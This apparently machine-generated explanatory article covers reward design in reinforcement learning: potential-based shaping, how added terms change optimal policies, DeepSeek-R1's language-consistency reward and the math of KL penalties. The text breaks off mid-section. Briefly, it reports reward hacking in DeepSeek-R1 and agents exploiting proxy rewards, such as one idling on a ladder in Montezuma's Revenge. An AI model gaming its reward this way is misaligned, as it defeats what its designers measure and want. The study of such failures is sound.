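# Auxiliary reward terms meant to change the optimal policy: KL penalties, action costs and safety costs

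## Rewards, optimal policies and added terms

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the designer attaches to events, such as a point for winning a game or for giving an answer that passes a check. Designers usually add other terms, such as bonuses for progress and penalties for taking actions, for drifting away from a model that already behaves acceptably, or for dangerous events. Some of these terms are meant only to speed up learning, while others are meant to change which behaviour is best. A theorem from 1999 shows which additions can change the best behaviour and which cannot.

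### States, actions and policies

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent picks an action a in the current state s. The environment then moves to a next state s′, with a probability that depends only on s and a, and the agent receives a reward R(s, a, s′). In a maze, the state is the square where the agent stands and the actions are the four directions. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the action to take or the probability of taking each action.

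A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. The discounted return of a run is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the first reward. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 adds 0.9 to the return if it comes one step after the first reward, and 0.81 if it comes two steps after. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected discounted return. Several policies can tie, and "the optimum" refers to all of them.

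The base reward is the reward before the designer adds any terms. An auxiliary term is one the designer adds, multiplied by a weight that sets its strength. Both differ from the designer's objective, which is what the designer wants to achieve. The base reward may express only part of that objective.

### A bonus that rewards going in circles

Suppose an environment has two states, A and B, and a goal. The agent starts at A, from where it can only go to B. From B it can return to A or go to the goal, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. Going straight to the goal gives no reward on the first step and 1 on the second, so its discounted return from A is 0.9. Moving between A and B forever has a return of 0, so the optimal policy is to go straight to the goal.

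Suppose the designer fears that the agent will take too long to stumble on the goal and adds a bonus of 0.3 for each entry to B, since B lies on the way. Finishing is now worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. An agent that loops collects 0.3 at once, 0.3 again two steps later, and so on without end:

0.3 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.3 / 0.19 ≈ 1.58

The best policy under the new reward never reaches the goal. Experimenters ran into this problem well before anyone had a theory of it. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The cyclist rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Parr's *Shaping* (2024) describes a robot footballer that is rewarded for getting the ball, so it "vibrates" against the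 ball and never tries to score.

The sum above is one case of a general formula. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, considered a bonus that rewards all progress and does not penalize going back. A loop of L steps, repeated forever, is then worth up to the total progress made in one round divided by 1 − γᴸ. They trained agents with this kind of bonus on two small grid tasks, measuring progress by straight-line distance to the goal. None of the 20 runs learned either task, and the trained agents looped in nearly every episode. When they used the same distances in the form of bonus that the 1999 theorem prescribes, 17 of 20 runs learned.

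### The theorem and its proof

That form comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential. For a move from s to s′, add to the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. By the theorem, a term of this form is sufficient to leave the optimal policy unchanged, whatever the environment and base reward. The form is also necessary, since no other added term has this property across all environments, apart from trivial changes such as rescaling the whole reward.

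The proof of sufficiency fits in a few lines. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, the added terms contribute a discounted sum of

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes out of the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on down the line. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. Only the two ends survive:

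γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the path is infinite, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first of these terms goes to zero. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not affect. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the full ranking of policies unchanged.

In the example, suppose B has a potential of 0.3 and everything else has a potential of 0. Entering B now adds 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 to the reward, and leaving B by either exit subtracts 0.3. One round of the loop gives a discounted return of 0.27 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0. Finishing gives 0.27 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.9, the same as without shaping. The agent still gets an early reward for entering B, but the discounted penalty for leaving cancels it.

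Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as a learner without it whose initial estimates of each action's value include Φ. This also explains why the shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, since a learner's initial estimates don't affect which policy is best.

### What "necessary" means

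The necessity half means that, for any term outside the potential form, somebody could construct an environment in which the term changes the optimum. The same term may do no harm in a particular environment. Ng and colleagues write that other terms may yield suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process).

If the bonus for entering B is 0.2 instead of 0.3, looping is worth about 1.05 and finishing 1.1, so the agent finishes, even though the bonus is still not potential-based. The agent prefers looping once the bonus exceeds about 0.21, but this threshold depends on the reward for reaching the goal. If that reward is 0.5 instead of 1, a bonus of 0.2 makes looping worth about 1.05 and finishing 0.65, so the agent loops.

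A designer who knows the task completely can therefore choose from more added terms than the theorem suggests. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterised all the reward changes that preserve the optimum in a given task, a larger set than the potential-based one. Partial knowledge helps much less. The original proof allows for environments in which any state might follow any other, including a jump from one corner of a grid to the opposite one. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) showed that even when the designer knows which moves are impossible, potential-based shaping remains the only added term guaranteed to preserve the optimum in every environment consistent with that knowledge. This holds provided that wherever two different next states are possible, different actions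 could lead to them. For example, a designer who knows that the world is a grid, but not where the walls are or how often the agent slips, can't rely on any other bonus to preserve the optimum.

### Where the guarantee fails

The most common failure occurs at the end of an episode. If a run stops after n steps, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains, and it depends on where the policy ends the run. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, entering the first brings 1000γ and entering the second brings 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first, which has no reward of its own, for any discount factor above 10/99 (about 0.1). Setting the potential to zero wherever a run ends fixes this.

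Grześ applies the same rule to runs that a time limit cuts off, as do Müller and Kudenko (2025) in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Khabibullaev and Dandekar left the potential in place at their limit of 324 steps and calculated the resulting error. With a discount factor of 0.99, discounting reduces the remaining term to about 4 per cent of the potential by that step. An error this small is tolerable in many tasks, but it grows quickly as episodes get shorter.

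Müller and Kudenko also point out a less obvious version of the mistake, which is to add the same constant to every reward. This amounts to shaping with a constant potential. It is harmless in a task that never ends, but in a task with an ending the potential is not zero at the end, so the optimal policy can change. If 0.2 is added to the reward at every step of the example, looping forever collects 0.2 / 0.1 = 2, while finishing collects 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.28, so the agent loops.

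Another mistake is leaving out the discount factor, which Parr says sometimes happens in practice. The resulting term, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), exceeds the correct one by (1 − γ)Φ(s′), which acts as a small bonus for being in a state of high potential. With a potential of 3 at B, the bonus is 0.3 for each entry to B, which brings back the looping values of 1.58 and 1.2.

Potentials can change during training without breaking the guarantee, provided that neighbouring shaping terms still cancel. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this requires each term to use the potential in force when the agent leaves one state and the potential in force when it arrives at the next. Many systems learn again from stored experience, and the terms stop cancelling if such a system recomputes the arrival potential of a stored step with a newer function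 but keeps the old departure potential.

Designers often don't impose the form that guarantees an unchanged optimal policy. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes reward functions as program code. It states that these rewards lack the discount correction and may include penalties for standing still, so they don't carry that guarantee. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate, though it can still change which path is best. A bonus given at every step can make delaying the end of the episode the better choice.

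### Advice dressed up as a potential

People who want to help an agent seldom think in potentials and would rather call a move good or bad. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed dynamic potential-based advice, a method meant to accept any such advice and still preserve the optimal policy. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, proved in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) that the method does not always preserve it.

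The method turns the advice into a reward, such as +1 for a recommended move, and learns a potential Φ(s, a) from the negative of that reward while the agent trains. The agent receives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) as a bonus. Once Φ has converged, its learning rule makes this bonus equal to the advice reward on average. The agent is then effectively trained with the advice added directly to its reward, which potential-based shaping is meant to avoid.

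The original 2015 proof mishandles the term left over after telescoping. Because this potential depends on the action as well as the state, the leftover term is −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. To recover the true optimum, the agent must add Φ back before it compares actions. The proof added back the initial Φ, which the method sets to zero, so the correction had no effect. Behboudian and colleagues showed that the agent must add back the current Φ at every step.

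They tested this on a two-by-two grid with advice that rewarded moving away from the goal. The agent using the corrected method converged to the optimal policy, while the agent using the original method did not, even with more exploration at the start. However, when the advice was good, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. They prefer to replace the method with one that leaves the reward unchanged and biases the choice of actions towards the advice by an amount that fades to zero.

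### The best policy and the policy an agent learns

A correctly defined potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it can still encourage bad actions during training. One of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grids contains lava, which ends the episode with no reward. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal, and zero at every ending, as the theory requires. Halfway along the path, a step into the lava therefore earns a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns only about 0.12. The bonuses add up to the same total over any whole episode, so lava is never the best choice, but an untrained agent cannot yet predict those totals. With straight-line distance as the potential, 53 per cent of early training episodes ended in lava, compared with 23 per cent without shaping.

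A potential that used the shortest walkable path did speed up learning on that task. On an easier grid without lava, where the agent could see only a five-by-five patch, 3 of 10 runs with the same potential never learned, while every run without shaping learned. The experimenters could not establish why. These experiments used small tasks and a single learning algorithm, but they show that leaving the optimal policy unchanged does not guarantee that training will find it.

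### Which terms can move the optimum, and which should

Most terms that designers add to change behaviour do not have the potential form. A penalty on an action, for example, depends on the action, as does a bonus proportional to the log-probability that a model assigns to it. *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) works through the second example. The sum of these bonuses along a path does not telescope, so the optimal policy may change. That is a risk if the designer only wants faster learning, but it is necessary if the aim is to change behaviour.

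The theorem identifies which terms can change the optimal policy, but whether a term should change it depends on the designer's objective, which is not part of the theorem. Suppose that A and B are two doors, that the designer wants a guard robot to keep walking between them, and that the goal is the charging dock where its shift ends. The bonus of 0.3 for each entry to B now has the intended effect, because it makes patrolling worth 1.58 and docking only 1.2. The potential-based version would remove this effect and send the robot to the dock. The arithmetic is the same as before, and only the designer's objective has changed.

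## Intended and accidental changes of the objective

Judging a bonus like the guard robot's requires a standard outside the reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues set out such a standard in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* by separating two functions that researchers usually treat as one.

### Evaluation and guidance

Singh and colleagues borrow the word "fitness" from biology. A fitness function scores the whole history of an agent's life and represents what the designer wants. A reward function supplies the numbers that the agent learns from. The designer's problem is to find the reward function r that leads to the highest expected fitness F:

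r* = arg max E[F(h)]

Here h is the history that results when a particular agent learns from r, and the average is over all the environments the agent might face. One candidate for r is the fitness function itself, so the best candidate does at least as well as the fitness function. It can do better if the agent has too little time, memory or computing power to find the best policy.

In one of their simulations, an agent lives for 20,000 steps on a grid with two boxes, and its fitness is the number of times it eats. The boxes contain no food for the first 10,000 steps. The best reward function they found gave −0.05 for most hungry steps but only −0.01 for a hungry step just after the agent had opened a box. The agent therefore practised finding and opening boxes and was ready when the food arrived. Some other reward functions made the agent keep both boxes open even more often, but it didn't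 take the time to eat. Both kinds of agent were following their rewards, so we can tell which reward was a good choice only by comparing the agents' fitness.

Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, call these two roles of reward evaluation and guidance, and note that conventional reinforcement learning uses one function for both. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, conjecture that an agent without limits gains nothing from a separate guidance reward, because it would already do as well as possible with the designer's reward.

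All of this work assumes that the designer can write down the fitness function. Often the designer has only a base reward that expresses part of the objective, or expresses it with errors. The learner may also fall short of the best policy under that base reward. Designers add auxiliary terms to deal with both problems.

### Three purposes and two questions

Some terms add a preference that the base reward omits. For example, a program that marks mathematical answers right or wrong does not check their length or language. Other terms guard against errors in the base reward. Such errors are common when the reward comes from a model that predicts human approval, because the model sometimes scores bad answers highly. A term can also help a limited learner, as the box-opening reward did.

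We can sort these purposes by asking whether the designer would keep the term if the base reward were exactly right, and whether they would keep it if the learner could optimise perfectly. A base reward is exactly right if it correctly measures everything it is supposed to measure. For example, a program that always marks answers correctly is exactly right in this sense, even though it does not assess language.

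| Purpose of the term | Keep it if the base reward were exactly right? | Keep it if the learner were perfect? |
|---|---|---|
| State an omitted preference | Yes | Yes |
| Guard against errors in the base reward | No | Yes |
| Help a limited learner | Yes | No |

A term that guards against errors in the base reward matters even more with a perfect learner, which would find every error that raises its score. A term that both guards against these errors and helps the learner may still be worth adding if only the base reward is exact or only the learner is perfect, because one of its two purposes remains. To distinguish such a term from a preference, the designer can imagine an exact base reward and a perfect learner together, since only a preference would then still be worth adding.

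Whether an auxiliary term should change the optimal policy depends on its purpose. A term that expresses a preference must be able to change it, even at some loss of base reward. A term that guards against a faulty reward must also change it, because the policy that scores highest may do so by exploiting the faults. A fall in base reward is then not evidence of harm, so the designer needs another measure, such as human judgement of the results. A term meant only to aid learning usually doesn't need to change the optimal policy, so potential-based shaping, which preserves that policy, is the safe choice.

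Singh and colleagues point out an exception. Shaping that preserves the optimal policy is of limited use to a learner that can never reach that policy. Such a learner may need a lasting incentive for behaviour that a perfect learner would find without help. The designer then accepts a change in the optimal policy because the agent behaves better with the added term. This benefit depends on the agent's limits, so a term that helped a weak learner may harm a stronger one that optimises the reward more fully.

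### Step charges, randomness and discounting

The same term can serve different purposes. A small penalty on every time step expresses a preference if the agent is a courier with a customer waiting. In many maze tasks, the designer cares only that the agent gets out, and uses the penalty to improve exploration, which a perfect learner would not need help with. Singh and colleagues saw this effect in their grid with boxes. Among the reward functions that distinguished only between eating and not eating, the best gave a small negative reward on every step when the agent was hungry. The agent's value estimates began close to zero, and each action it tried turned out slightly worse than that, so the untried actions looked better and the agent explored efficiently.

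The per-step penalty did not change the best policy in that world, where the agent could not end its life early. In a task that the agent can end early, such a penalty can change the best policy, as can any constant added to every reward. Suppose the goal is 30 steps away and gives a reward of 1, a lava pit one step away ends the episode with no reward, each step adds a penalty of 0.05, and there is no discounting. Reaching the goal gives a total of 1 − 30 × 0.05 = −0.5, while stepping into the lava gives −0.05, so the best policy is to step into the lava. Neither the designer who wants speed nor the one who wants exploration would endorse this. A term with a legitimate purpose can still change the objective by accident if its weight is wrong.

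An entropy bonus rewards a policy for spreading its probability over several actions. Designers usually add it to encourage exploration, which a perfect learner doesn't need, so they would normally remove it or let it fade. A designer who wants a model to write varied stories would keep the bonus, because variety is part of the objective.

A bonus that lasts for the agent's whole life can still be a learning aid. In another of Singh and colleagues' environments, food reappears in places the agent cannot see, and the best reward they found always favours actions the agent has not taken recently. An agent that remembered where it had already looked would search well without the bonus. Booth, Knox and colleagues point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that although Sutton and Barto's textbook advises designers to reward what they want achieved and not how, Sutton and Barto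 add a similar bonus in one of their own algorithms.

Changing the discount factor can have the same effect as adding an auxiliary term. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) proved that, for several temporal-difference methods, lowering the factor is equivalent to adding an explicit penalty to the quantity that the algorithm minimises. In temporal-difference learning, the agent corrects its estimate of one state's value using its estimate for the next. Lowering the factor can improve results when data are scarce. A designer who lowers it for this reason would raise it again with unlimited data, so in that case the lower factor is a learning aid. It represents a preference instead if earlier rewards really are worth more, as with money that earns interest.

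A lower discount factor can also change which policy is best. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 ten steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later reward is worth about 1.81, so the agent should wait. With 0.9, it is worth about 0.70, so the agent should take the 1. Singh and colleagues treat the discount factor as a setting of the agent that is not part of the fitness measure. If the designer's objective is the undiscounted total, waiting is better whichever factor the agent uses.

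Changing the discount factor can have a large practical effect. Booth and colleagues trained agents on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and its score was the number of steps on which it was not hungry. With one reward function, the average total score over training was about 87,000 to 102,000 at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 5,000 to 20,000 at 0.99. Across the 5,196 reward functions they tested, the rankings at the two discount factors were almost unrelated. The scores depend on how well the agents learned as well as on which policy was best, so they don't isolate the change in the optimal policy. But they do show that a reward tuned with one discount factor may not work with another.

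### The language reward in DeepSeek-R1

A clear example of a preference comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how its researchers first trained a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. The model became much better at mathematics, but it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its chain of thought, the reasoning text that it writes before an answer. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added a language-consistency reward:

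language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

They added this number directly to the rest of the reward. If a correct answer is worth 1, a model that writes a fifth of its reasoning in another language loses 0.2. Switching languages then increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points. Without the language reward, any improvement would be enough.

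The researchers tested the term by training a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Language consistency gradually deteriorated during training without the term and stayed stable with it. Performance with the term was comparable on the mathematics benchmark and slightly worse on the coding benchmark. The researchers kept the term because people prefer readable reasoning. The answer to both questions is yes, because a perfect check of the answers would still ignore the language of the reasoning, and a perfect learner would still mix languages whenever that helped it to answer. The small loss in coding therefore came from an intended change to the objective, though the test covered only one small model.

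*Think Natively* (2025) found a more extreme version of the same conflict in a model trained to reason in many languages. When the researchers removed its language-consistency reward, accuracy rose, but the model answered every question in English. The reward was therefore essential to the project's purpose, even though it lowered accuracy.

DeepSeek's researchers saw another loss in coding that they did not accept. For general questions, part of the reward came from a model that scored helpfulness, and as this score rose during training, performance on programming problems fell. They describe this as reward hacking, in which the model exploits flaws in the reward without doing what people want. They used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning. The language reward also made coding worse, but unlike the helpfulness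 reward, it achieved something the researchers wanted.

A rise in the base reward is easier to interpret. No policy can beat the optimum under the base reward, so if adding a term raises the base reward, the learner must have been falling short without it. *DeepDive* (2025) tested two auxiliary terms on a model that answers hard questions by searching the web. A reward for following a strict output format kept accuracy about 2 percentage points higher throughout training. A penalty on redundant searches raised accuracy late in training and cut the number of tool calls by about 14 per cent. Both terms appear to have helped the learner, though the inference is not exact because the researchers measured accuracy on benchmark questions rather than the training reward. The search penalty may also reflect a preference for fewer searches, since searches take time and money.

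### A bonus that stops the agent halfway

Learning aids are a common source of accidental changes because they often reward a step on the way to the goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, constructed a small example in which such a reward leads to the worst possible outcome. It has three states:

- the common state, with a reward of 0
- the instrumental goal, which is only a means to an end, with a reward of −1
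- the terminal goal, which is what the designer wants, with a large reward M

The agent can move or stay. In the common state, a move succeeds only with a small probability ε, so the agent spends about 1/ε steps there before a move succeeds. A move from the instrumental goal leads straight to the terminal goal, after which the agent returns to the common state. The designer wants to maximize the long-run average reward per step.

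The best policy is always to move. One round takes 1/ε + 2 steps on average and earns M − 1, so the average reward is

(M − 1) / (1/ε + 2) = ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

Now suppose the agent trains on a proxy for the true reward that differs from it only at the instrumental goal, where the proxy gives M/20 instead of −1. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the policies compare as follows.

| Policy | True average reward | Average proxy reward |
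|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Move to the instrumental goal and stay there | −1 | 5 |

The agent that maximises the proxy goes to the instrumental goal and never leaves. Its average true reward is −1, the lowest any policy can get. The terminal goal still gives 20 times as much proxy reward as the instrumental goal, but the agent can collect it only about once every 102 steps.

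Staying is best under this proxy only if ε is below 1/19. If ε is 0.1, a round takes 12 steps, always moving earns an average proxy reward of 8.75, and the agent behaves as the designer wants. Potential-based shaping would avoid the problem at any ε. Without discounting, the shaping term for staying in a state is that state's potential minus itself, which is zero, so staying at the instrumental goal would still earn −1.

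Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers a whole family of proxies. They define the value of a state as the total future reward, above the long-run average, that the best policy can expect from there. The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high value. A proxy conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from rescaling and adding a constant, it equals

(1 − β) × reward + β × value

The theorem applies to proxies whose β is at least β*, where β* can be any positive number. If M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy optimal under such a proxy has a true average of −1. The proof shows that M above 9/β*² and ε below β*/3 suffice. In the numerical example, the M/20 proxy corresponds to a β of only about 0.06.

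Such a bonus can arise without anyone writing it by hand. Developers often learn a reward from people's choices between short pieces of behaviour, and people naturally prefer pieces that end in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people choose this way, but the learning method assumes they judge only the immediate reward, the learned reward can become a copy of the value function. They assume unlimited data and comparisons between single moves. With this learned reward, the agent in the three-state example stops halfway for every ε between 0 and 1, as long as M is above a threshold that is barely more than 1 when ε is small. The base reward is already wrong before the designer adds anything, which is the situation that calls for a guard.

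They identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to this error: the agent cannot often visit the states with high reward, and it can often visit some states whose value is high but whose reward is well below average. The theorem applies only to the three-state example, and they expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real systems, but they point to a 2018 experiment that has both properties. An agent trained on a learned reward played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which it had to use a ladder on the way to a key. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely, which the game allowed, whereas completing the level would have ended the game and any further reward.

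### Is the sum itself the objective?

One objection to sorting terms this way is that no change to the objective can be accidental, because the objective is whatever sum the agent optimises, and the algorithm doesn't distinguish a base reward from an addition. Singh and colleagues themselves write that reward functions "determine the problem the learning agent is trying to solve". On this view, a designer who adds a bonus has set a new problem, and an agent that stops halfway has solved it.

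The objection is right about the agent, but the designer also has a standard, which the reward may fail to meet. Booth and colleagues asked 30 reinforcement learning experts to write rewards for the task with food and water. All of them knew the score they had to maximise, and the best performers earned a cash bonus. Even so, 16 submitted a reward whose best policy fell short of the best possible score in at least one layout of the grid. One participant gave a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under that reward was to stand at the water and drink forever. Every algorithm on offer could learn from the plain score, so participants did not need to shape the reward, but 97 per cent of them did.

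Half of the participants named an error in their reward at least once before they changed it. If the sum were the objective, no such error would be possible, because an agent that earned the most reward would succeed by definition. The same kind of mistake occurs outside laboratory exercises. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied eight simple checks to the rewards in 19 publications on self-driving cars and found several recurring faults.

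The objection is stronger when the designer has no written score. People who train language models often discover what they want only when they see what the model does. If DeepSeek's language reward had caused a large loss in coding instead of a slight one, the researchers might have kept it, reduced its weight or dropped it, and they may have had no definite preference before they faced that choice. In that case, whether a designer would endorse a change on seeing it has no definite answer in advance, and the designer may come to approve of a result simply because training produced it. This is harder to do if the designer has written down beforehand what the term is for and how much loss of base reward is acceptable.

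## What a KL penalty makes optimal

Developers of language models commonly add a KL penalty to keep a model from drifting too far from a reference policy, usually the same model before reinforcement learning. In simple cases, a designer can work out before training which policy the penalty makes optimal and how much base reward that policy gives up.

### The formula

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose the trained policy gives answer y with probability π(y) and the reference policy gives it with probability ref(y). Then

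KL(π, ref) = Σ π(y) log[π(y) / ref(y)]

where Σ adds up over all possible answers and log is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. The order matters, since KL(ref, π) is usually a different number. If r(y) is the base reward and β is the weight of the penalty, the policy's score is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π, ref)

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the best policy in a few steps. At the optimum, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another cannot raise J. The derivative of J with respect to π(y) must therefore equal the same number c for every answer:

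r(y) − β log[π(y) / ref(y)] − β = c

Solving for the logarithm gives

log[π(y) / ref(y)] = r(y)/β − (c + β)/β

The last term is the same for every answer, so after taking exponentials it becomes a constant factor. The probabilities must add up to 1, which settles its value:

π*(y) = ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

J is strictly concave, which means that it has a single peak, so no other policy scores as high.

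Suppose a question has three possible answers, with reference-policy probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.70, 0.54 and 0.74. Dividing each product by their sum, 1.98, gives the optimal policy's probabilities.

| Answer | Reward | Reference | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.25 | Optimum, no penalty |
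|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Third | 2 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Average reward | | 0.40 | 1.02 | 1.96 | 2 |

With β = 1, the optimal policy earns just over half of the maximum possible reward. A policy that always gave the third answer would earn 2, but its KL divergence from the reference is log 10, or about 2.30, so its score would be −0.30. Leaving the model unchanged scores 0.40, and the optimal policy scores 0.68.

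The formula also implies that the odds between any two answers under the optimal policy are their odds under the reference multiplied by exp(reward difference / β). Adding the same constant to every reward therefore doesn't change the optimum. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. An answer that the reference never gives has zero probability under the optimal policy, however high its reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every answer nonzero probability, so does the optimal policy.

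For a language model, an answer is a whole text, so Z is a sum over every text the model could write. Nobody can compute that sum, so developers have to approximate the optimal policy by training or sampling.

### Two bonuses in one penalty

Expanding the logarithm splits the penalty into two parts:

−KL(π, ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log ref(y)

Here H(π) is the entropy, −Σ π(y) log π(y), which is highest when the policy spreads its probability evenly. The other part is a bonus that is larger for answers more likely under the reference. In the example with β = 1, this bonus is −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30 for the three answers, and adding it to the rewards gives −0.36, −0.61 and −0.30. Without the entropy bonus, the best policy would always give the third answer, or the first if β were 2. The entropy bonus spreads the probability over several answers.

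The bonus for favoured answers is an ordinary reward term, because the reference never changes. The entropy bonus is different. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the penalised reward of a single answer as

r(y) + β[log ref(y) − log π(y)]

The last term depends on the policy, so the same answer can earn a different reward later in training even if the environment hasn't changed. In the example, this adjusted reward is 0.68 for all three answers at the optimum. If the policy gave one of them more often, that answer's adjusted reward would fall. If the reward were instead fixed at 0.68 for every answer, all policies would tie. The 1999 theorem on potential-based shaping covers added terms that don't depend on the policy, so it does not apply to this one. Because this term does depend on the policy, the best policy can be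 random, whereas with a fixed reward there is always an optimal policy that picks a single action in each state.

If the reference gives all answers the same probability, the bonus for favoured answers is the same for each and doesn't affect the optimum. Only the entropy bonus remains, so entropy regularisation is a KL penalty with a uniform reference. In the example, the optimal probabilities would be 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 at β = 1. An entropy bonus is usually meant to encourage exploration, whereas a pretrained reference, according to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), preserves behaviour that the developers want to keep. A uniform reference would be a poor choice for a finished language model, since almost all random strings of words are nonsense.

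### The reference as a prior belief

Bayesian inference multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The formula for the optimum has the same form. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence, and the optimum as the updated belief, or posterior.

This reading is literally true in some cases. For example, if the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, the optimal policy is the reference policy's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

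The three-answer example works in the same way once we subtract 2 from every reward, which leaves the optimum unchanged and makes the highest reward 0. The evidence terms become 0.14, 0.37 and 1. If we draw drafts from the reference model and keep each one with probability equal to its evidence term, about 27 per cent survive. The three answers' shares of the surviving drafts are 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37, the same as in the optimum for β = 1. Methods that filter a model's output and methods that retrain the model can therefore have the same target, as Korbak and colleagues point out.

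The reading also explains what training does when it falls short of the optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) both state that maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising the divergence from π*. In full,

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

In the example, the unchanged reference scores 0.28 less than the optimum, and 0.28 is its divergence from the optimum.

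Korbak and colleagues use this result to argue that the penalty belongs in the objective even when the reward is correct. Without it, the optimal policy writes only the highest-scoring text, or a few texts that tie. They say that nobody would want such a model, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the learner explored every possible text. They see the penalty as a way to specify a preference for varied and fluent text, so they intend it to shift the optimum. Developers also use the penalty to guard against faulty rewards, but this argument doesn't establish whether that works.

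The argument is weaker for tasks such as translation, where a user may want only the best output. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that a full distribution lets developers measure how uncertain the model is. They add that the most probable output is often poor.

Korbak and colleagues also question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework for training language models. They argue that maximising reward without a divergence term makes models degenerate, and that a method other than reinforcement learning gets comparable results by minimising a divergence from a target distribution. This is a good reason to think about the target distribution first, but the designer still needs a good reward, since the reward determines the target, and still has to choose β. If the reward is a log-probability, β = 1 has a natural meaning, but if it is a score from a model of human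 approval, Bayes's rule does not determine how much more a score of 2 should count than a score of 1. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little guidance on such settings and does not yet explain why, in one set of experiments, reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence.

### Many correct answers

A program that checks mathematical answers typically gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Many different texts can earn the 1. Without a penalty, a policy that always writes the same correct text earns the same reward as one that varies among all of them.

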